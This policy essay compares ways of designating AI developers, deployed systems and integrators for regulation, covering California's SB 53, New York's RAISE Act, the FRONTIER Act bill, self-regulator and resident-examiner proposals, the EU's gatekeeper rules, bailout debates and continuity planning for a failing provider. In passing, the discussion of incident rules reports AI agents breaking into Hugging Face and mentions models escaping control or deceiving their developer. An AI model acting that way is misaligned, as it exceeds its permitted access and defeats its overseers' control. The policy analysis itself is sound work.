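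Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a serious danger. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that published no report would face no fine under the law.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, even for large developers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, and the EU could fine it up to $600 million. SB 53 probably relies more on publicity and whistleblowers than on fines.

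The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Neither an outage at a thousand hospitals, however many patients it harmed, nor a biased model that rejected loan applicants across the country would count. If one faulty agent stole $1,000 from each of two million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but the law does not specify whether the thefts would count as a single incident.

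The incident rules have a similar gap. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so the break-in was probably not reportable on that ground. It might have been reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

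California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

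The two laws are now very similar, but New York's is stricter in some ways. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a statement that names its principal owners and pay a share of the state's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

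This resembles financial designation more closely than SB 53 does, though companies put themselves on the list and the office does not decide whether their models are safe. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs. The office's power to require further reports without a new law may matter more, because the office could use it to add duties as models change.

### Federal bills that would override the states

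The main threat to both state laws comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one (pre-emption), and SB 53 expressly gives way if that happens.

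In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate the organisations that deploy and use AI.

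| | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Company test for fuller duties | Revenue above $500m in the previous year | Revenue above $500m in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn |
| Company test for the top tier | None | None | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn |
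| Compulsory outside checks | None | None | Yearly audit; continuing assessment in the top tier |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | None | Yes, by order of the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an order |
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Bill |

The federal bill would be much stricter than the state laws it would displace. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)) classifies loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

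Companies in the top tier would have to hire an independent verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The danger is that a verifier will go easy on the company that hires it, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. To reduce this risk, the bill would have the Commerce Department license verifiers and revoke the licence of any that overlooks serious weaknesses. But developers would still choose among the licensed verifiers, and might prefer a lenient one.

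The bill's company tests have two weaknesses. First, a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would fall below the revenue threshold, so it would not need a safety framework or audit, even if it had the most capable model in the world. Second, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training a dangerous model became much cheaper, they would need a new law to cover the companies that could then afford it.

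Senators were working on a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53 therefore appears to remain in force, and New York's law is due to follow in January.

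### The case for designating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that American law should single out large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Their first argument is that the features of models go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the month in which Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many larger ones. It almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it. Models like this also perform better with more time to work on a question, which a measure of training compute does not capture. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of their models.

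Their better argument is that many dangerous choices do not concern any single model. A company might fail to protect a research method that would help a hostile government build its own powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews risky decisions. It might also own a very capable agent that has no secret information about pathogens and a much weaker model that has some. Each could pass its own safety tests, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A rule about the company could require it to examine the combination.

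Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous, whether or not it called the result a new model.

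They compare this with the way American law treats drugs and banks. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory because the manufacturer has become careless, so the law can approve it as a product. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so supervisors watch the bank. An AI service is more like the bank's product in this respect, because its provider keeps changing it and must keep defending it against new attacks. (The comparison is weaker for an open-weight model, which its developer cannot take back.)

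For illustration, they propose covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold is easy to check and spares start-ups. They also consider a mixed design, in which a company with a model that meets a set test comes under rules that cover its wider conduct. SB 53, which became law nearly three months later, is close to this mixed design.

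### What a company test misses

The simplest objection is that companies would cheat. A group that spends $1.5 billion could divide the work among three subsidiaries that each spend $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because so few firms are at the frontier. This seems right, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates.

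Small firms are a harder problem. A company that spends $50 million making a powerful open-weight model better at designing viruses could produce something more dangerous than anything its larger rivals sell, but it would be far below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. A company test is therefore worth having, but it isn't enough on its own. A power like the EU's to designate a model below its compute threshold would be a useful addition.

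A company test could also burden harmless businesses, since some leading AI developers sell advertising or groceries. The burden depends on the duties imposed. SB 53 counts a group's entire revenue, so a supermarket chain with sales of $50 billion would become a large developer as soon as it began to train its first frontier model. But its duties would cover only frontier models and the people and computers that work with them, not its shops. A regime that supervised the whole company, as the Federal Reserve supervises a bank, would be much more intrusive.

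Spending is also a poor measure of dependence. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that an attack on a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do dramatic harm even if the underlying model had no catastrophic abilities. Yet their threshold would cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion and had hardly any customers, but not a company that spent $200 million on a model most hospitals relied on.

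### The case for designating the deployed system

Ball and Ramakrishnan also provide much of the argument for looking at finished products. They write that an AI system's abilities and risks depend increasingly on its "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and that safety is often a property of the whole system.

Suppose a model misreads one invoice in every 1,000, and two companies each use it on 100,000 invoices a month, worth $2,000 on average. It misreads 100 a month at each company. At the first, a clerk approves every payment and catches 95 of the errors, so $10,000 of payments go wrong. At the second, an agent pays the invoices itself, and $200,000 of payments go wrong. The second system does twenty times as much damage with the same model, a difference that neither testing the model nor inspecting its provider would reveal.

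The obvious difficulty is the number of systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect a person's access to work, credit and other services. They argue that advertising a job on social media might have triggered these requirements. They add that users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, let alone correct it.

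Designating only a few widely used systems could avoid much of the paperwork. But it would not help users find flaws in the model, so the provider would still need its own duties.

Whether integrators would then be hubs depends on who sets the permissions. If a thousand companies each connect Claude to their own payment software and decide what it may do, there are a thousand different systems, and the model's provider is the only hub. If the same companies buy a finished agent from one integrator, the integrator is a hub too. It could expose all of them to larger errors overnight by raising the agent's default payment limit from $1,000 to $10,000, and the model's provider might notice nothing unusual.

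A sensible test would be based on how many organisations use the system, what it can do without human approval, and how long it would take to replace. These criteria are close to the EU's for technology suppliers to banks. The second criterion would be the hardest to apply, since customers can change an agent's permissions at any time. A regulator could start with the integrator's default settings and require the integrator to report how many customers had loosened them.

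### A self-regulator for AI

The 2026 proposals for a new American regulator focus mostly on developers. They respond to the government's improvised interventions that year. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

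Thomas wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Membership is compulsory, the industry funds it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Google published a similar plan in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another version, which was under review at the White House.

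Thomas would admit as a member any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. The supervising agency could also designate companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid membership. The agency would control the threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. It would eventually replace the threshold with a test of capabilities. Anthropic's own plan would instead use a combination of financial measures. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not have a vote.

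Members would have to pass safety tests before using a model, even internally. Examiners would check their work from the choice of training data onwards. If the body was slow to write a rule, the supervisor could set a deadline and then write the rule itself. A levy on computing providers would pay for staff, some of whom might cost $1 million a year.

The greatest danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does, and let the supervisor veto candidates. But FINRA has thousands of members, and the AI body might have six. Thomas argues that rivals would want one another inspected, since each rule costs some companies more than others. That may work when their interests differ, but it would not help if all six wanted a weak rule on, say, internal testing. The supervisor's power to write its own rules is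 therefore the most important part of the design, and it would need legislation and expert staff.

### Resident examiners

Another proposal is to supervise leading AI companies continuously, much as governments supervise large banks and nuclear power stations. Supervisors could demand documents, question staff and read the records of internal tests at any time. Periodic reports, by contrast, give a company time to prepare, and tests before a release may come too late if the danger arises while the company is using the model for its own research.

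In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups. The same arrangement for five AI companies would take 75 to 100 people, at least twice as many as the EU unit that evaluates models had in July 2026. The examiners could work mostly from their own offices, as British bank supervisors do. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants because much of what they inspect is physical. AI examiners might need to be on site only when they study a model's internal workings, because doing so elsewhere would create another copy of the model that someone could steal.

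Advocates would limit this supervision to frontier companies, perhaps three to six in the United States, with lighter rules for the rest. They have not settled on a numerical test, but with so few companies, officials could probably name them without one. A company that objected would then want reasons, as MetLife did.

Examiners who work with one company for years may come to share its point of view, or hope for a job there. Bank supervisors therefore rotate staff and make them wait before joining a firm they supervised. They also learned after 2008 that examining banks one at a time could miss dangers that arose between them, so they now study the same question at several banks at once. AI examiners would also need to work across companies, because a team that knew only Anthropic could not tell how Claude's agents would behave among a rival's.

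### OpenAI under each regime

OpenAI shows how much the choice of unit matters. It almost certainly meets both of California's tests and would almost certainly belong to the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

| Regime | What it designates at OpenAI | Test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global list of banks | Nothing | Score for banks only | The whole company |
| American council's non-bank power | Nothing | At least 85% of revenue or assets must be financial | The whole company, however many banks use it |
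| EU and UK rules for suppliers to finance | Nothing so far | Importance to financial firms, and how easily they could replace it | The whole company, until the authorities designate it |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT, as a search engine | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Perhaps chats without a search; other firms' products |
| EU AI Act | Its most capable models | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Continuity of service; how rival firms' agents interact |
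| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | The company | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500m revenue | Outages, bias, and harm below the catastrophic threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, in the top tier | More than 10^26 FLOP, with $5bn revenue and $10bn AI spending | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | The company | $1bn a year on AI research and development | Depends on the duties |
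| Thomas's proposal | The company, as a member | At least 10^26 FLOP, or designation for evasion | Most risks that are not catastrophic |

OpenAI therefore has several overlapping duties to assess the dangers of its models, but none of these regimes yet requires it to keep its service running for the businesses that depend on it. If its models failed for a week, it might not have broken any of the rules in the table. The financial supplier rules come closest to requiring continuity, but they do not yet cover OpenAI.

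### An integrator that trains no model

Suppose a software company sells 400 hospitals an agent for ordering medicines, and the agent runs on Claude. The company trains no models itself, but it decides which suppliers the agent can use, how much it can order without approval, and what it does when a drug is out of stock. If the company sets one of these rules badly, all 400 hospitals could run short of the same drug in the same week.

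Hardly any of the regimes would designate this company. It is not a financial firm, and there are too few hospital pharmacists for it to reach 45 million monthly users. The American laws and bills apply only to companies that train models. An integrator that fine-tuned Claude slightly would still be far below SB 53's threshold, because the law counts fine-tuning towards a model's total compute but requires a frontier developer to have used enough compute itself. The EU AI Act would treat the company as a customer unless it modified the model substantially. Some uses of the agent might fall under the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, but those rules apply regardless of how many customers a product has.

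Thomas's plan would apply to some integrators. If the company replaced Claude with a foreign open-weight model, it would have to use one that the supervisor had cleared and attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. It would have no comparable duties while it used Claude, even though the agent's ordering rules would be just as risky.

The integrator could still be liable under the EU's new product liability rules if a defective agent injured a patient. But that liability would arise only after the injury, and claims from across 400 hospitals could easily bankrupt a small software company.

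The rules for suppliers to finance are the exception. Britain has designated specialist suppliers such as Form3 and Broadridge regardless of whether they train models. If the integrator sold its agent to banks instead of hospitals, the Treasury could designate it for that service only. Health authorities could copy this, but they would first need to know which hospitals use which agents, perhaps from a register like the one EU financial firms keep.

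## Whether designation entrenches firms or promises them rescue

Suppose health authorities designated the software company whose agent orders medicines for 400 hospitals. The duties might cost so much that no small rival could afford to catch up. Lenders might decide that no government would let the company close. The authorities might also come to rely on the company's own engineers to tell them whether the agent was safe. Regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the firms it supervises, often begins this way.

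### What privacy law did to small suppliers

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm almost as much as a large one. If lawyers, tests and audits cost $10 million a year, they take 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% at one with sales of $50 million. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers a way to measure the effect on a digital market, because enforcement began across the EU on one day, 25 May 2018.

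Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and social-media tools. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018 and used software to record which suppliers each site contacted. Their connection appeared to come from France, so the sites treated them as visitors protected by the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. A week after enforcement began, the average site had dropped about 2 of its 14.5 suppliers.

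The sites mostly kept the large suppliers. Economists measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. In this market the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Among advertising suppliers it rose 25.3%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration fell slightly among the suppliers other than Google and Facebook.

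By the end of 2018 the index for the whole market had returned to its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The researchers gave more weight to the first week's results, because websites' use of suppliers had been growing for years and there was no clean comparison group. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The index may therefore have returned to that level because websites stopped worrying about the law, rather than because small suppliers learned to comply with it.

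The GDPR applied to large and small suppliers alike, so the study tells us more about uniform duties than about designation. But one possible explanation for its findings also applies to designation. Websites may have preferred large suppliers because they expected them to comply better, which would lower the websites' own legal risk. A hospital might choose a designated AI provider for the same reason, since officials had at least examined that provider, even if an undesignated rival was just as safe. Designation could then strengthen a firm's position even though it raised the firm's costs.

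### Sparing the small, and staying small

The usual answer to concerns about entrenchment is to confine the duties to firms that can easily afford them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold based on training compute puts little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can train frontier models and they do so only once or twice a year. This seems right about the cost of entry. Another $10 million for compliance will hardly deter a company about to spend $1 billion on training, and a start-up below the threshold pays nothing.

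*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also credits thresholds with narrowing scrutiny to fewer firms, but points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line. This gives firms a reason to stay below the line. Suppose duties costing $20 million a year begin at $500 million of revenue, and a company keeps ten cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. A company just below the line would have to add $200 million of sales to pay for the duties. It might prefer to stay where it is, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department, and such a sale would leave the market more concentrated.

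American banks have behaved somewhat like this. When the Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra rules at $10 billion of assets, banks slowed their growth as they approached that threshold and sped up once they had passed it, largely by buying other banks. In 2019 regulators replaced a single category of large banks, which began at $50 billion, with four categories. Fewer banks then clustered just below $50 billion, but clusters appeared below two of the new thresholds, at $100 billion and $250 billion. Smaller steps between categories make each threshold less important, but banks still have an incentive to stay below it.

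An AI developer can also become large without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier abilities with less training compute than the law assumes: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers a question. None of the threshold regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on the compute used to answer questions.

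### A designation that is meant to open markets

The EU's Digital Markets Act designates companies because they are already entrenched, and it imposes duties on them that are meant to help their rivals. These companies, called gatekeepers, may not favour their own products, must make their services work with competing ones, and must let customers take their data elsewhere. The Act isn't a safety law and doesn't require gatekeepers to plan for outages.

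The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two numerical conditions, though the company can argue that it is an exception. First, the company must offer the service in at least three member states and have had either a turnover in the Union of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Second, the service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union in each of the last three years.

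The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds, after an investigation. It must find that the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, that its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable. On 25 June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure meet these criteria. Its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), cites their large and settled customer bases, the high cost of switching providers, and investments that seem to have outpaced competitors'. It adds that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and that the two companies appear to capture much of the new demand.

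The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) calls the step unusual because the DMA was built around numerical thresholds. Those thresholds suit an app store better than a cloud service. A patient who books an appointment on a hospital's website has probably never heard of the cloud company that hosts it, and it is unclear whether she counts as that company's user. A legal analysis from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the problem as a mismatch between platforms and pipelines.

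ICLE, an American law-and-economics research group, objects that the designations could turn "gatekeeper" into a synonym for "big". It also says that Britain examined the same firms on a fuller record and settled for voluntary commitments, and that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers switching between clouds. By contrast, the Open Markets Institute, in *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, accuses the two companies of locking in customers and excluding competitors. The Commission's evidence of lock-in looks fairly strong, but its claim about a gateway is weaker, because a hospital's patients do not find it through Amazon. In November 2025 the Commission also opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud, and it would have been more natural to settle that question first.

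It is unclear whether the EU has made a final decision on designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft was ready but that the timing could slip, and no final designation had been confirmed by early December. If they are designated, the companies will have six months to comply, so the effects on the market will not be visible before the middle of 2027. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

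Suppose a company pays Amazon $1 million a year, a rival offers the same service for $800,000, and moving would cost $500,000. The move would take two and a half years to pay for itself, so many managers would not bother. If portable data and compatible software cut the cost of moving to $100,000, it would pay for itself in six months.

Rules that make switching easier are attractive for AI hubs because they can make a hub less central. A rule for model providers might let customers export their stored instructions, test results and agent settings in a form that competing models can use. A ban on cloud providers favoring their own products could also help developers who sell their models through Amazon or Microsoft, which both have their own models. But more competition doesn't necessarily mean more diversity. If switching became effortless, every lender might move to whichever model was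 best that month, and all of them would then be exposed to the same faults.

### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

Fear of a government rescue became a public argument in the United States in November 2025. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of that year and had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for data-centre financing, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?*. She withdrew the remark within a day, saying the word had "muddied the point".

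David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers of frontier models: "If one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Quartz). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (post reproduced in part by Tom's Hardware). *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that officials said a backstop was not under consideration.

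Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not convinced. In a letter to Sacks and another adviser (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the economy until the government had no choice but to rescue it. Altman could, without contradiction, favour tax credits for the whole industry while refusing guarantees for his own data centres, but the request for loan guarantees is harder to reconcile with his denial.

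A guarantee can be valuable even if nobody calls on it. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion, has a 4% chance of defaulting each year, and would repay half the loan if it did. Lenders expect to lose 2% a year, or $200 million, and add this to the interest they charge. If the government guarantees the loan, they can drop this extra interest. The company saves $200 million a year and taxpayers take on an expected loss of the same size, but in most years the government pays nothing, so the guarantee appears to cost nothing.

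Sacks's reply is better than a bare promise because it gives lenders a reason to believe it. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, goes further and argues that no technology company is too big to fail, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. But the argument about substitutes assumes that the five companies fail one at a time. If investors lost faith in AI generally, several might run out of money at around the same time. Pressure for a rescue might also come from OpenAI's suppliers and their lenders. OpenAI has made large commitments to Oracle, Microsoft and other suppliers, and some of them have borrowed or built because of those commitments. Their lenders would lose money even if every ChatGPT user quickly switched to another chatbot.

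Warren's office reported in January, in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), that the White House had never answered her letter. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a rescue. On 20 November the campaign group Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Such pledges are easy to make in a calm year but may not hold in a crisis, since even the Swiss authorities, who had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, did not use it.

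All this happened without any government designating OpenAI as systemically important in the financial sense. Any expectation of rescue comes from the company's size and its debts to others, which would remain if governments refused to designate it. A list could still strengthen that expectation, as the share prices of banks on the global systemic list suggest. The risk seems small under the EU AI Act, which offers no access to public money. It would be larger for a list of AI companies whose services the state had declared indispensable.

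### Rescue from insolvency and protection from lawsuits

People use "bailout" for several kinds of help that have quite different effects.

| Form of help | Who gains most | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for new loans | The company and its lenders | Taxpayers, if the company defaults |
| Rescue of an insolvent company | Its lenders, and its shareholders if the terms are generous | Taxpayers, unless the company repays |
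| Cap on liability | Shareholders | Injured people, unless a public fund pays them |
| Temporary money to keep the service running | Customers | Taxpayers, unless they are first in line for repayment |

A government can rescue an insolvent company and still wipe out its shareholders, which gives future owners a reason to be careful. A liability cap, however, protects shareholders directly, even when the company is solvent. Suppose a provider worth $100 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year. This would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year, so a provider liable for all of it would spend the money. If the law capped its liability at $10 billion, the provider would save only $100 million a year, so it would not spend the money.

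Such a cap has precedents. American law has limited the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957, partly because insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and an AI provider could make the same argument. It might also ask for a less visible protection, such as a rule that a company which follows its regulator's procedures has taken reasonable care. That rule would help the company considerably if it had written most of the procedures itself, as companies do under California's SB 53. A designator worried about moral hazard should watch for this kind of protection at least as closely as for a rescue, because it can be granted without a crisis and attracts less attention.

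### How an AI provider could fail safely

A promise not to rescue a company is more believable if its failure would be bearable. In *What if Facebook goes down?* (2020), Carl Öhman and Nikita Aggarwal examined what would happen if a very large platform closed. They worried about the communities that depended on it, the personal data it held, and the historical record that later generations would lose. They found existing insolvency and data-protection law inadequate, and suggested treating such firms as systemically important technological institutions, by analogy with banks.

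A model provider's business customers can switch more easily than Facebook's users, who cannot take their friends with them to another site, because another model can do most of the same work after some testing. They need time to switch, and an insolvent provider may be able to give it to them. Suppose a provider earns $10 billion a year and spends $6 billion running its existing models, $8 billion developing new ones, and $3 billion on its debts. It loses $7 billion a year and will soon run out of money. But if it stops developing new models and a bankruptcy court suspends the debt payments, it earns $4 billion a year more than it spends. It can then keep the service running, at least until customers leave for newer models.

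The calculation depends on the provider's computing contracts, which may require minimum payments, as Anthropic's do. American bankruptcy law generally lets a company abandon contracts it cannot afford and leaves the supplier to claim damages alongside other creditors, but a provider that abandoned too many computing contracts could not run its models. A continuity plan would therefore need the host to agree beforehand to keep running the models for, say, six months. A reserve equal to six months of running costs, $3 billion in this example, would make the host more willing to agree.

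The plan would also have to protect the model itself. An administrator trying to save money for creditors might first dismiss the engineers who watch for misuse. The model's weights, its trained parameters, may be the company's most valuable asset, so creditors will want to sell them to the highest bidder, who may be a careless company or a hostile government. Bank failures carry no risk quite like this. A regulator could require its approval for any sale of the weights and, if no acceptable buyer appeared, have the provider retire the model after giving customers notice.

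Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, shows some of what happens when an AI firm goes bankrupt without a special regime. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and users' data would transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

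Ordinary bankruptcy law was enough to transfer the service to a new owner and keep it running. But hardly any businesses relied on it, so this was an easy test. The case also supports Öhman and Aggarwal's concern about data, since people had confided in a company that no longer exists in the same form, and public officials had to step in to contest the sale. Injured families may have to share the proceeds of the sale with other creditors. Requiring the company to carry more insurance would have helped them more than any continuity plan.

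Customers can prepare too, as financial firms in the EU and Britain already must. A lender could keep 2,000 old loan applications and run them through both its main model and a substitute every few months. If their decisions differ on 3% of the applications, staff have 60 cases to examine, which is a few days' work that they couldn't spare time for during a failure. The lender should also check that the substitute doesn't run on the same cloud as the main model.

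One customer can easily switch to another AI provider, but it may be impossible for all of a failed provider's customers to switch at once. If a provider with 40% of the market failed and its customers all turned to a rival with 30%, the rival would have to serve more than twice its usual load overnight. The rival could perhaps rent the failed provider's computers, but only if somebody had arranged this in advance. No single customer has a reason to arrange it, so a regulator should probably do so.

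### When the regulator needs the firm

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A short list of designated firms makes this easier in one respect, because the cost of a rule falls on only a few companies. Suppose a rule would cost six companies $50 million each and bring $2 of benefit to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having, since its benefits total $600 million and its costs $300 million. But each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists against it, while someone who would gain $2 has little reason to contact a legislator in its favor.

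A short list also makes the relationship between the regulator and the firms easier to watch, because journalists can follow the later careers of officials who supervise six companies much more easily than those of officials who supervise six thousand. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for adding or releasing a firm helps too, though the reasons published for Prudential's release settled little.

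An AI company may capture its regulator without lobbying. It knows far more about its model than the regulator does, designs many of the tests, and can hire the regulator's best engineers for several times their salary. Officials may sincerely come to share the company's view of a risk, as resident examiners can. The best protection is probably regulatory staff who can run their own tests, which is one reason the size of the EU's AI Office matters. A levy on the industry, like New York's, can pay for them, provided the companies cannot reduce it when they dislike a decision.

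Governments are also becoming customers of the firms they supervise. If a tax authority processed its returns with one provider's model, an order to suspend that model would stop tax collection, and the regulator would hesitate to issue it. The regulator might also use the same model to read the provider's safety reports, so it would be wise to keep a tested substitute of its own.

Public ownership would create a sharper conflict. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, an article in a conservative magazine, reported President Trump's interest in government stakes in AI companies and objected that they would concentrate power in Washington. There is a case for stakes in a rescue, because taxpayers who take the losses should share in any recovery. But if the government owned 10% of a provider worth $500 billion, an order that delayed a dangerous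 model and lowered the company's value by 2% would cost the Treasury $1 billion. The official deciding whether to sign the order would work for the government that stood to lose that money.

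## One supplier behind many decisions: rental pricing software and shared AI models

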